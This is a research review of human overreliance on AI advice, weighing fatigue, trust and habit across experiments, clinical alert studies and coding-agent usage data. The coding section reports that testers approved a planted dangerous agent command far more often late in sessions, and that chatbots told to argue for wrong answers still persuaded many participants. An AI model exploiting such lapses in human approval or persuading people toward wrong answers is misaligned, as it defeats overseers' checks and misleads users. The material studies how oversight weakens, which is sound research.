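| Time spent after first answer | 58 s | 43 s | 43 s |
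| Confidence in own first answer | 76 | 76 | 70 |
| Confidence in the AI's advice | 84 | 81 | 78 |
| **Everyone else** | | | |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 65% | 76% | 74% |
| Time spent after first answer | 48 s | 43 s | 50 s |
| Confidence in own first answer | 55 | 54 | 47 |
| Confidence in the AI's advice | 77 | 74 | 69 |

By this measure, the experts' decline shrinks to about 5 percentage points, too small to be reliable with 55 people. Everyone else corrected more of their mistakes later than at the start. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that experts who always got advice ended up less receptive than those who sometimes got none, but only weak evidence that receptiveness fell among those who always got it.

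### Whether effort caused it

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment. At the end, they asked participants how demanding it had been to understand the AI and decide when to rely on it. On a five-point scale, experts who always got advice averaged 2.6, and experts who sometimes got none averaged 2.1. The other participants averaged 2.8 whether or not they always got advice.

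The experts' ratings fit the researchers' account, but they explain only a small part of the difference in switching. In the researchers' model, the lower burden raised experts' switching by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. The model leaves almost no direct effect once burden is included, but it assumes that this effect is the same for experts and everyone else. Since most participants were not experts, the model can't show that burden accounts for the difference among experts. People who had rejected a lot of advice may also have looked back on it as hard to judge.

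Trust might be another explanation. The advice was always sound, but it may not always have seemed so. An expert who put the $5,000 in a low-fee index fund could be told to choose a mix of stocks, bonds and a little cryptocurrency, which the researchers counted as equally good. People who always got advice had about three disagreements of any kind with the AI in the first six tasks, compared with one in the other group. Some experts may have concluded that the AI's disagreements were unjustified.

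The data don't support lost trust as the explanation for the gap, though they can't exclude it. Among experts who always got advice, those who had encountered more disagreements were no less likely to switch at the end. Confidence in the advice fell by 6 points over the series in this group and by 9 points among the experts who sometimes got no advice, yet the latter kept switching. If lost trust had caused the gap, confidence should have fallen more among the experts who always got advice.

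The instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation, because one group had read that any advice they got would be high-confidence and valuable. The researchers note that experts in both groups switched about equally often before the first time advice was missing. But with only about 30 answers in each group, an early difference of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

### Which answer takes the least effort

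Under the effort explanation, people who stop checking should drift toward whichever answer takes the least work, although the usual assumption is that they drift toward the AI. The easiest answer is normally the AI's when advice is concurrent and their own first answer when it is sequential. In the finance experiment, participants' first answer was preselected, so anyone who didn't want to read another 200 words only had to confirm it.

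Declining effort should therefore raise agreement with concurrent advice and lower switching with sequential advice. Growing trust should raise both. Sequential advice is the better test because the two explanations predict opposite trends in switching.

If the decline among self-rated experts is real, it fits the prediction for declining effort. But everyone else switched nearly three quarters of the time on the last two tasks, even though keeping their first answer would have been just as easy. If saving effort were all that mattered, they should have kept it much more often.

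The rule from the start of this section can explain the difference if *p* is the chance people see of their own answer being wrong, when that is the answer they keep if they ignore the advice. Judging by their confidence ratings on the last two tasks, experts who always got advice put this chance at 30%, and everyone else put it at 53%. By this rule, reading the advice was worth about three quarters more to the second group. As reading becomes more tiresome, confident people should give up sooner than people who doubt their own answers.

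Experts switched about half as often as everyone else, even though they were more confident in the AI's advice, so trust in the AI doesn't explain the difference. Experts stood out for also being much more confident in themselves.

Response times partly support this reading. Among people who always got advice, by the end experts spent 15 seconds less than before on the problem after giving their first answer, while everyone else spent about as long as before. But experts who sometimes got no advice also became 10 seconds faster between the first two tasks and the last two, and they didn't switch less often. The times vary so much from person to person that these differences may mean little.

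Earlier experiments are consistent with the prediction but do not confirm it. Overreliance rose during Zhang and colleagues' single session, where the advice was concurrent, but growing trust would have had the same effect. In Kornowicz and Thommes's sequential predictions, switching stayed level, but declining effort could have had an effect that was too small to detect or was offset by growing trust.

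An effort explanation that can predict both a rise and a fall in switching to the AI's answer fits almost any result, unless researchers say beforehand which answer takes less effort to give. They could control this by changing which answer is already selected on the second screen. Half of the participants could find their own first answer selected, and the other half the AI's. If people are saving effort, the first group should switch to the AI's answer less and less over 40 tasks, and the second group more and more. If they are coming to trust the AI, switching should rise in both groups.

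### Tired students and unedited answers

In everyday use, people can also be tired before they consult an AI. Zuin and Donadel (2026), in *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, surveyed 383 Italian university students, 332 of whom had used generative AI in the previous three months. The AI users reported how often they used AI output unchanged for six kinds of study task, including generating ideas, writing text and searching for information. They also completed questionnaires on their decision fatigue and their inclination to think critically.

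Decision fatigue on its own did not significantly predict the use of unedited output. Critical thinkers generally accepted less unedited output, but fatigue weakened this link for several of the tasks. The strength of the evidence depends on how one corrects for testing several tasks at once.

This is roughly what we would expect from the cost-benefit rule. Fatigue makes checking harder, but that only changes the behavior of people who would otherwise have checked. A student who always pastes in whatever the chatbot writes without checking it would do the same when tired.

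But a single questionnaire can't show that fatigue caused anyone to stop checking, because deadlines might leave students both tired and short of time to edit. The survey measured general fatigue, not fatigue while using the AI, and it didn't follow students over a series of tasks to see whether their reliance changed. People who accept answers without thinking may also misremember how often they do it.

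A student who uses unedited output may have read a good answer carefully and found nothing to change, so unedited use isn't the same as overreliance either. To study the effect of fatigue, researchers could contact the same students several times a day, just after they have used an AI, and ask how tired they are and what they checked. They would also need to look for mistakes in the AI's answers and count how many the students let through.

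## Experiments that track trust from task to task

Zhang and colleagues suggested growing trust as a possible reason why overreliance rose in some of their short sessions. This explanation combines the claim that people trust an AI more as they use it with the claim that this happens however the tasks are arranged. The two claims need different evidence, because trust might grow only when the AI is very accurate, or only when nobody points out its errors. In either case, changing the design could stop trust from growing.

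### Trust as a running estimate

The simplest model treats trust as a person's running estimate of how often the AI is right. Suppose people start with an expectation *t* and hold it as firmly as if they had already seen the AI do four tasks. After *n* more tasks,

trust = (4 × *t* + number of successes) / (4 + *n*)

The four is arbitrary, and a more stubborn person would need a larger number.

Someone who expects the AI to be right 75% of the time raises that estimate to 80% after a correct answer on the first task and lowers it to 60% after an error. The error has three times the effect because it was more surprising. After 50 tasks with an AI that is right on 80% of them, this person's trust is just below 80%. One more success would then raise it by only 0.4 points, and one more error would lower it by 1.4.

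The table shows how trust changes over those 50 tasks for four people who use the same AI.

| Person | Trust at the start | Trust after 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 75%, notices every error | 75% | 80% |
| Expects 90%, notices every error | 90% | 81% |
| Expects 75%, notices half of the errors | 75% | 89% |
| Expects 75%, notices every error and counts it three times | 75% | 58% |

In this model, trust rises only if the AI seems to do better than the person expected. Two people lose trust even though the AI never changes, one because they started with high expectations and the other because they give errors more weight. The person who misses half of the errors ends up trusting the AI too much, because they count each unnoticed error as a success. More exposure mainly makes a person's estimate of the AI's performance harder to change.

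### Accurate advice and bad first sessions

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. Those with the accurate AI gave significantly higher trust ratings as the series went on, and they trusted it more overall than the others trusted the inaccurate one. The number of tasks can't explain this difference, because everyone saw the same number of cases. Explanations written in a human-like way increased trust in the accurate AI but had no general effect on trust.

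Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people over three online sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent and a nearby supermarket. They could ask an AI for a suggestion and check the details of the house before submitting it. The AI was either right or wrong for a whole session, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible sequences. Participants rated their trust at the end of each session.

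Averaged over all eight groups, trust didn't change from session to session (*p* = 0.88). Half of the groups had a working AI in any given session, so on average the AI was right half the time. Within the groups, trust closely tracked the AI's accuracy. It fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one. In the group that had one bad session and then two good ones, it recovered and kept rising.

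People trusted the AI more on average if it did well only in their first session than if it did well only in their last. But among the groups for whom it did well in two sessions, the order made no significant difference.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also report how often people submitted the AI's suggestion after opening it. Because the sequences were random, people who got the same kind of advice in the same session can be compared by their earlier experiences. The counts below are calculated from the shares in the paper. Most people are counted twice within a row because each session had two searches.

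| Suggestions submitted after opening | After only good sessions | After only bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions, session 2 | 60% (47 of 78) | 57% (35 of 61) |
| Wrong suggestions, session 2 | 36% (27 of 75) | 8% (4 of 52) |
| Correct suggestions, session 3 | 86% (32 of 37) | 70% (21 of 30) |
| Wrong suggestions, session 3 | 11% (4 of 37) | 13% (2 of 15) |

The second row is some of the best evidence for the trust explanation. One good session two days earlier made people far more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. They had done at most two searches that day, so a long series of tasks can't have worn them out.

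But the effect was gone in the third session. People who had seen the AI succeed four times out of four accepted hardly any of its mistakes. Participants found the right house 92% of the time in the third session, up from 66% in the second, so they may have become better at checking houses, or the last searches may have been easier. Either way, a good record didn't keep raising overreliance. The experiment had no group that did all six searches in one sitting, so it can't show whether spacing them out made a difference.

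### How accurate an AI must be to gain trust

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists compared a picture of the pills in a bottle with a picture of the prescribed ones and accepted or rejected the bottle. They did 100 checks without AI and 200 with it. After each check with the AI, they learned whether they and the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The AI was normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose enough pictures that it got wrong to lower its accuracy to 79%.

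Trust rose by 2.98 points on average after a correct prediction and fell by 15.80 after a wrong one. If these changes stayed the same, trust would neither rise nor fall in the long run at an accuracy *p* for which

*p* × 2.98 = (1 − *p*) × 15.80

This gives *p* = 15.80 / 18.78, or about 84%. The AI's accuracy in the experiment was below that level, so the pharmacists should have lost about 1 point of trust in it per check. At the AI's normal accuracy, their trust would have risen by 2.7 points per check.

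These rates can't hold for long, because at a loss of 1 point per check, even someone who began with complete trust in the AI would have almost none left after 100 checks. Kim and colleagues found that the changes in trust shrank with experience, by 0.037 points with each further success and 0.402 with each further error. If they shrank at a constant rate over 100 checks, a success would have raised trust by about 4.4 points at the start and 1.5 at the end, and an error would have lowered it by about 20 points at the start and 12 at the end. The break-even accuracy would then have risen from 82% to 88%, because successes lost a larger share of their effect than errors did.

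The two averages may also measure the size of the changes regardless of direction. The paper's breakdown by type of prediction shows smaller net changes, about 1.9 points up and 11.7 down, which put the break-even point near 86%. So 84% is a rough guide for these pharmacists and this AI, and the threshold could be quite different for other people.

Kim and colleagues interpret the larger effect of errors as a negativity bias, meaning that people react more strongly to failures than to successes. The running-estimate model could explain the effect more simply. In that model, an error moves trust *t* / (1 − *t*) times as far as a success, where *t* is the person's current trust. At 84% trust, the ratio is 5.3, the same as the pharmacists' ratio. If the pharmacists trusted the AI about that much, its errors may have had a larger effect only because they were more surprising than its successes.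 Comparing reactions at different levels of trust would show whether there was also a bias.

The way the AI gave its advice also affected trust. When the AI wrongly rejected the right pills, trust fell by 16 points if its assessment had been on the screen from the start, and by 18 if the assessment appeared only after the pharmacist had correctly accepted the bottle. If the pharmacist had made the same mistake as the AI, trust fell by only about 11 points, though this happened rarely. Pharmacists seem to have blamed the AI less for errors they had also made.

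### Learning about an AI without feedback

Outside experiments, nobody tells a pharmacist after each bottle whether the AI was right, but people can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. In Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which had more. They then heard an opinion from one of four advisers, presented as people with faces and recorded voices, and could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback.

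In a task with two options, a person who is right with probability *a* and an independent adviser who is right with probability *b* agree with probability

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of tasks and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. People can therefore use how often they agree with each adviser to work out which is better, although the agreement rate understates the accuracy of both. They can judge advisers more accurately by also considering how confident they are in their own answers. If they are 90% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, they can count the adviser as having a 10% chance of being right. If they were only guessing, they learn almost nothing from the disagreement.

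In the first experiment, with 46 people, participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and moved further towards their advice. The effect didn't differ significantly between those with and without feedback. In the second, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right on about 60% of tasks but agreed with the participant on 80%, because it tended to make the same mistakes. Another was right on 80% but agreed on only 60%. Without feedback, trust ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Even with feedback, people gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

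This helps explain how trust could grow in an experiment like Zhang and colleagues', where people and the classifier probably found some of the same biographies misleading. When a person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, which makes the AI seem more accurate to that person. Practice could also increase trust, even if the AI doesn't change. If a person's accuracy on a task with two options improves from 70% to 90%, their agreement with an 80% accurate adviser rises from 62% to 74%, and the adviser seems to be getting better.

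Participants in the dot experiments could not improve in this way, because the software adjusted the task's difficulty to keep their accuracy at about 71%. In the first experiment, neither trust nor the influence of the advice changed significantly over 500 trials. That counts against the idea that people come to trust an adviser simply by spending time with it, although the advisers seemed human, so the result may not apply to AI.

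Concurrent advice makes agreement even less informative. If someone reads the AI's suggestion first and then finds it convincing, they agree partly because the suggestion influenced them. They may still take the agreement as independent confirmation and trust the AI more on the next task.

### Assistants that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered those again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some experiments included a third group, for whom it was right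 half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, so the researchers could measure how its record affected whether participants switched answers.

| Switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
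| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The rates were lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence. That experiment also assigned feedback at random, so it gives the fairest comparison. When people got feedback, they were much more willing to switch if the chatbot had a good record. People who got no feedback followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

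Participants were more easily persuaded of some true claims than of false ones, particularly when they were confident in their first answer. So they used some judgment in evaluating the arguments. But without feedback, resisting a bad argument in one conversation didn't make them more careful in the next.

These results seem to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. The designs explain much of the difference. Jones and colleagues selected the first four questions so that each participant had been right on two and wrong on two, all with high confidence. The always-right and always-wrong chatbots therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Participants couldn't tell which was better by counting agreements, even if they gave more weight to the answers they were sure of. In everyday use, a person who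 knows something about the subject would learn more from whether the chatbot agrees with them.

The experiments also provide little evidence that trust has to build up. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, switching was high from the first conversation and showed no trend. In the first, which gave feedback, switching rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations with the always-right chatbot and fell from 56% to 35% with the always-wrong one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people mostly lose it when they learn of errors.

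That may be too strong. In their fourth experiment, which used a newer chatbot and gave feedback, 83% of people across the always-right and half-right versions of the chatbot switched in the first conversation. In the last conversation, 90% of those with the always-right version switched, an increase that could be due to chance. But the researchers had the chatbot argue for the true answer in about three quarters of those first conversations and in only half of the last ones. When they used first conversations with a more similar mix of true and false answers, they estimated a rise from 74% to 90% (*p* = 0.04). Five conversations are also too few to show whether trust gradually rises over 50 tasks.

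### When the AI gets worse partway through

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, made a supposed AI less accurate in the middle of a long series. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, which were either abstract shapes or real and fake photographs, into two categories. They had sorted the same images alone in an earlier session, and this time they saw the AI's suggestion with each image. The suggestion had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% for three blocks of 24, and 90% again for the last 72. The paper mentions feedback only for practice tasks.

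The abstract says that trust increased and distrust decreased after the AI's accuracy declined. But in the results section, participants reported lower trust at the end of the faulty phase than before it, and the other comparisons of trust over time showed no clear change. If trust rose after the faulty phase, it did so while the AI was giving good advice again, so the rise isn't evidence that people trust an AI more as it gets worse.

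People noticed that something was wrong, but it didn't help them much. Their ability to tell the categories apart fell during the faulty phase and then returned to its earlier level. Participants did no better at the end than at the beginning, although the researchers had expected the errors to make them more careful. Asking half of the participants at the start to stay skeptical didn't help either. That half accepted 77% of the suggestions, compared with 78% for the others.

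### Trust ratings and what people do

Rising trust ratings over a series do not reliably show that people also defer more. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) shows why. In the study, 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, read 21 short patient descriptions, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust from 1 to 7 before learning whether the AI had been right. The AI was right on 10 cases and wrong on 11.

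The clinicians rated their trust about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, so on average they sensed a difference, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. In one of the two sets of cases, trust ratings also fell slightly over the series, by 0.027 points per case. In the other set, ratings stayed level.

The AI was right on the first four cases and made its first mistake on the fifth, where 28 of the 68 clinicians (41%) accepted the wrong recommendation. On the ten later mistakes, an average of 51% did, even though feedback had by then shown them that the AI was often wrong. The cases came in a fixed order, so the first mistake may just have been easier to spot. Still, the clinicians showed no sign of becoming harder to mislead as the AI's record got worse.

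Jones and colleagues found a similar gap. People who received feedback while using the always-wrong chatbot said afterwards that it had often been incorrect, rating this at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Yet 61% had switched to its answer in their last conversation with it. They had little confidence in their own answer to that question, and people who have no idea of the answer may follow an adviser with a poor record because they have nothing better to go on.

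Ratings and behavior can differ the other way too. In the second dot experiment, people without feedback didn't rate accurate advisers as more trustworthy, but accurate advice still influenced their answers more. In the legal cases, trust ratings for the accurate AI rose over the series, but the researchers report only that behavioral trust did not decline. Kim and colleagues measured only ratings, so their break-even point can be used to predict when pharmacists will say they trust an AI more, but not when they will stop checking the pills.

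### Whether trust grows regardless of design

These results don't fit the stronger claim that trust grows whatever the design. The AI's accuracy determined whether trust rose or fell in the housing study, and feedback determined whether people adjusted to the chatbot's record at all. The order of good and bad sessions also mattered sometimes. Trust that starts high, as it did with the chatbots, may have little room to grow.

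Trust can still grow when an AI is usually right and people miss many of its errors. Going by the pharmacists' numbers, people would slowly lose trust in an AI that is right on 80% of tasks, like Zhang and colleagues', if they noticed every error, but would gain trust if they missed more than about a fifth of its errors. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment followed roughly half of the wrong suggestions, so they probably missed more than a fifth. The pharmacists' numbers come from a very different task, but the calculation makes growing trust a plausible cause of the drift in that experiment.

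Lower effort and higher trust can also reinforce each other. Someone who gets bored and checks less will notice fewer errors, so the AI will seem more reliable, which is a reason to check even less. A rest might restore this person's energy without correcting their inflated opinion of the AI. In such a case, the question of whether effort or trust caused the drift has no simple answer, but researchers could find out which changed first by measuring both from the beginning.

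### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether boredom or built-up trust explains overreliance by changing one thing halfway through a long series of tasks. Switching to an unfamiliar AI looks most promising. If the new AI is as accurate as the old one and uses the same screen, a bored person has no reason to start checking again, but the trust people built up in the old AI should be lost. The test would fail if people trust any new AI as much as they trusted the chatbots at first, so researchers would have to ask participants about their trust just before and after the switch.

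Higher pay is the weakest test because, by the cost-benefit rule, it makes checking more worthwhile for both bored and trusting people. It could therefore only help to identify habit. Revealing errors works better if researchers tell people the AI's actual error rate, because that should change little for people who already know how often the AI is wrong but can't be bothered to check.

Tasks without AI show whether people are putting less effort into the work in general. But they can fail to reveal a decline only in how carefully people check the AI's advice, because people who get no suggestion have to think of an answer themselves.

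The table shows what each explanation predicts for a series in which overreliance has already risen. It treats the explanations as separate, although more than one may apply to the same person.

| Change during the series | Less effort | More trust | Habit | Experiments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest break | Overreliance drops, then rises again | No change | Little change | Zhang and colleagues tried short sessions; unclear result with 47 people |
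| New, unfamiliar AI | No change | Overreliance drops towards its starting level | No change if the screen stays the same | None described so far |
| Higher pay for correct answers | Overreliance drops | Overreliance drops | Little change | Less overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, no clear benefit in Haduong and Smith's reviews; no comparison of early and late tasks |
| Revealed errors | Little change if people already know the error rate | Overreliance drops | Little change | Jones and colleagues varied feedback from the start; it made people rely less on a chatbot that was always wrong |
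| Unaided tasks mixed in | Accuracy on them falls, unless practice makes up for it | Accuracy on them holds steady or improves | Accuracy on them holds steady or improves | Tejeda and colleagues alternated blocks with and without AI, and Kim and colleagues included a block without it; no trend reported for the unaided tasks |

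## Use of AI over weeks and at work

Zhang and colleagues put breaks of at least an hour between their short sessions. Someone who uses an AI every other week for a month, or for years as part of a job, has much longer to recover. If such people still follow the AI more as time goes on, tiredness within one session can't be the whole cause. But trust, habit and boredom with the work can last from one session to the next.

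### A month of discussing the news with an AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked people to judge whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake. Participants completed three sessions of about 40 minutes, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them for up to nine rounds with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers recruited 105 people from the US and the UK, of whom 67 remained after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

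Participants' agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. The paper's figure caption and discussion section give the week 0 value as 23.0%, which would make the rise 5.5 percentage points instead of 7.6. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Most of the rise came by week 2, and the change from week 2 to week 4 was not significant (*p* = 0.168).

These percentages describe how people talked, not which answers they gave. The researchers searched the conversations for phrases that express agreement, such as "yes", "okay", "sure" and "I see", using a list compiled by a language model. The chatbot often asked whether its explanation had helped, and a polite "yes" counted as agreement. "I see" is also on their list of phrases that show independent thinking. The chatbot's questioning of participants, measured the same way, fell from 36% to 26%, which may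 have affected how they replied.

Final answers are a better guide to whether people deferred more. The researchers kept only items that the chatbot had classified correctly in a test, so a correct final answer was normally also the AI's answer. Participants changed 81.1% of their wrong first answers and 1.3% of their correct ones, and their accuracy rose by 21.3 percentage points on average. If *w* is the share of first answers that were wrong,

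0.811 × *w* − 0.013 × (1 − *w*) = 0.213

This gives *w* = 27%, so about 73% of first answers and 94% of final answers were right. Together with the paper's weekly figures, this implies that final accuracy was roughly 96% in week 0, 92% in week 2 and 93% in week 4. Participants therefore agreed with the AI in the end almost every time from the first session, and the rate didn't rise. They may have become friendlier towards the chatbot, or just terser, without deferring to it more. The study can't show whether overreliance changed, because the AI was right about the items it discussed.

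When people answered without the AI, their accuracy on the new items that followed the chatbot conversations was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. On the items at the start of each session, also answered without the AI, accuracy was 6.8 points lower, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.127). People may have tried less hard on their own after the AI had been doing the work, but they may also have been losing interest in the study, or the later items may have been harder. The study had no group that did the same sessions without AI, which the researchers name as a limitation.

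Rani and colleagues used participants' written comments to classify 14 of the 67 as becoming dependent on the AI and 8 as becoming more skeptical of it. These categories are loose, since the paper illustrates both with the same remarks by one participant.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Software development offers much larger records of what people do over months. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands itself instead of only suggesting code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let it run without approval.

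*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The increase was gradual, and Anthropic interprets it as trust building steadily. That would match the experiments in which reliance rose, though over months instead of minutes.

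Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Part of the rise in interruptions could be a side effect of the move to automatic approval. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but people who approve everything automatically have to interrupt to stop it. If this explained the whole rise, and the interruption rate for each way of working stayed constant, people who approve everything automatically would have to interrupt in about 21% of turns and everyone else in only 1%. This calculation is rough because it mixes shares of sessions with shares of turns, but such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced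 users probably interrupt more whichever way they work.

The most common reason users interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Since an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake, more interruptions show that people are still involved, but not that they let fewer errors through.

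Delegating more can also be a sign of knowing the work well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how much users seemed to know about the task in each session. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for experts and 5 for novices. Among sessions with users rated intermediate or higher, 28% to 33% ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passed tests, compared with 15% of novices' sessions.

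Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports a similar pattern for years of experience as a developer. Developers with one standard deviation more experience accepted the agent's edits at about a 6% higher rate, although Cursor had expected the opposite. Junior developers accepted more of the tool's autocomplete suggestions, though. These figures can't show drift, because an experienced developer may be new to the tool.

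### Dangerous commands late in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that measured how often people approve something they should have refused, which none of the records above shows. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

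Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, so overreliance rose from about 83% to 95%. Of the evidence from realistic work, this is the most similar to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the trend is in the same direction.

Anthropic's figures have weaknesses that could matter a lot. The company doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, or how many testers saw it late. If sessions lasted a similar time, testers who clicked through quickly would be more likely to reach 50 requests, so the late group would contain a larger share of careless testers even if nobody's behavior had changed. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check it had developed.

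Even if people do become less watchful, the cause could be something other than fatigue. Under the running estimate used earlier for trust, someone who starts out expecting 75% of commands to be safe will expect 98% to be safe after seeing 50 harmless ones, and may become less watchful without being tired.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic suspects that many people click by reflex, but also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Approving nearly all of those is sensible.

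The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they don't trust it in everything. Plans are more worth reading than permission requests because they come up less often and affect more of the work. But users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, which is seldom a reason to reject a routine command.

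### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Medical software has advised people at work for much longer than coding agents have. For example, it warns doctors about drug interactions or reminds them that a patient is due for a vaccination. These alerts usually follow fixed rules, so they are much simpler than a chatbot's advice. Clinicians override most of them. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that people respond less because they get too many alerts.

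Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. One is that clinicians are overloaded and can't pick out the useful alerts, and the other is that they get used to an alert and stop responding to it. The records covered three and a half years and included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

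Clinicians who got more reminders per patient visit accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who got five per visit would accept about half as large a share as one who got three. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

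The number of visits or patients a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. This counts a little against the idea that people respond less just because they have made many decisions. But the yearly total doesn't show how crowded a day was, since a clinician with few visits may have worked part-time.

These results compare different clinicians, so they don't show whether each clinician changed over time. To look for such change, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders from the month they were introduced. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a drop, and later in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the rest had no clear pattern.

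There was no general decline, but six reminders are few. The clinicians were also getting thousands of alerts a year already. If they had learned to dismiss alerts before the study began, their response rate to a new one would start low and have little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues mention an earlier randomized study by Embi and Leonard that did find a decline. Doctors in that study received alerts to consider patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

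Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. The difference may reflect good judgment rather than habit. If a patient has refused a vaccine, the doctor has the same reason to dismiss the reminder at the next visit.

Hospital staff respond in similar ways to other alerts. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. In some hospitals, nurses had turned alarms off or avoided them. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

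There is less evidence on what happens within a shift. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study was partly based on nurses' own reports. It compared nurses at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the same nurse overrode more alerts at the end of a shift than at the start. Busy wards may also produce both more alerts and more reasons to override them.

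### Radiologists who set the AI's answer aside

Professionals can also disregard AI that is far more advanced than a reminder. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an observational study of radiologists in a large US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung or breast cancer or to estimate the age of a child's bones. The tools' results often contradicted the radiologists' first judgment without explanation, which made radiologists in all three departments less certain.

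Only the lung cancer specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. They worked to relate each result to their own knowledge, although this took considerable effort and they were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments regularly ignored the AI's input or accepted it without much reflection.

This is a difference between departments, so it doesn't establish that anyone relied on the AI at first and later gave up. It does show that ignoring an AI and accepting its answer unexamined can both be ways to avoid work. When the AI gives no reasons, a radiologist who disagrees with it has little to check except the image they have already read, and either response lets them avoid rereading it.

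### Why some people approve and others dismiss

The coding records show reliance rising, as it did in some of the experiments, while clinicians mostly reject their software's advice. The effort explanation can account for both if people drift towards the easiest response, as the self-rated experts in the finance experiment may have done. Programmers can get on with their work by approving a command, and doctors can do so by dismissing an alert.

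But people may have learned how often a command or alert needs their attention. Most of a coding agent's commands are harmless, and many alerts give doctors no new information. Ancker and colleagues point out that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to matter. Someone who did this would approve nearly every command and dismiss most alerts without trying to save effort.

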